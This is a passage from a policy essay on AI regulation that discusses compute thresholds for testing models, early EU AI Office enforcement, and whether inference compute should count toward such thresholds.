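A fairly low compute threshold could determine which models are tested, and the test results could determine which developers face the strictest duties. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that 32 new models crossed 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and that 48 will do so in 2028. Testing that many is a large task but could be manageable if most needed only a short screening. The threshold would still miss models trained with less compute, especially specialised biological ones such as AlphaFold.

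The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, did not send its first formal requests for information until late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The office would have far more work if it also had to examine dozens of models for dangerous capabilities.

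### Counting inference compute

Inference compute is the computing a model uses to answer a request. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason longer, without training a larger model. Ord cites research in which a tenfold increase in inference compute improved performance about as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in initial training compute, though the gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude.

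Extra inference compute could sometimes make a model perform like one trained with far more compute. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP reaches the level of one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. A law based on training compute alone would exempt this model. Serving every customer this way would be too expensive, but an attacker might need only a few good answers.

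Counting inference compute toward the threshold is difficult because the developer doesn't control all of it. A customer can ask for more reasoning or run many copies at once, and anyone can do the same with open weights. The amount also varies by task, so a model might be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

Ord discusses a two-tier rule that would cover some of the distilled and efficient models that a single threshold misses. It would apply to models above 10^26 FLOP of initial training, and to models above a lower level, such as 10^24 FLOP, if their developers had trained them further to use large amounts of inference compute. The rule would add work, since Epoch AI's database already had 19 models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2023, compared with four above 10^25. Nearly every language model now gets some training in reasoning, so the condition on further training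 might exclude few of them.

Regulators could instead keep the training threshold and account for inference when they assess a model's risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks developers to consider inference in their own risk assessments. Inference used as part of training, such as generating data for the next model, is easier to handle because the EU counts it as training compute.

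During a spending plateau, leaders might use their budgets to give existing models more time to reason instead of training larger ones. Their models would improve while the largest training run stayed almost the same size, so neither kind of training threshold would reflect the improvement. A follower could match the leader's training compute and come under the same rules, but remain well behind because the leader used many times as much compute on its hardest tasks.
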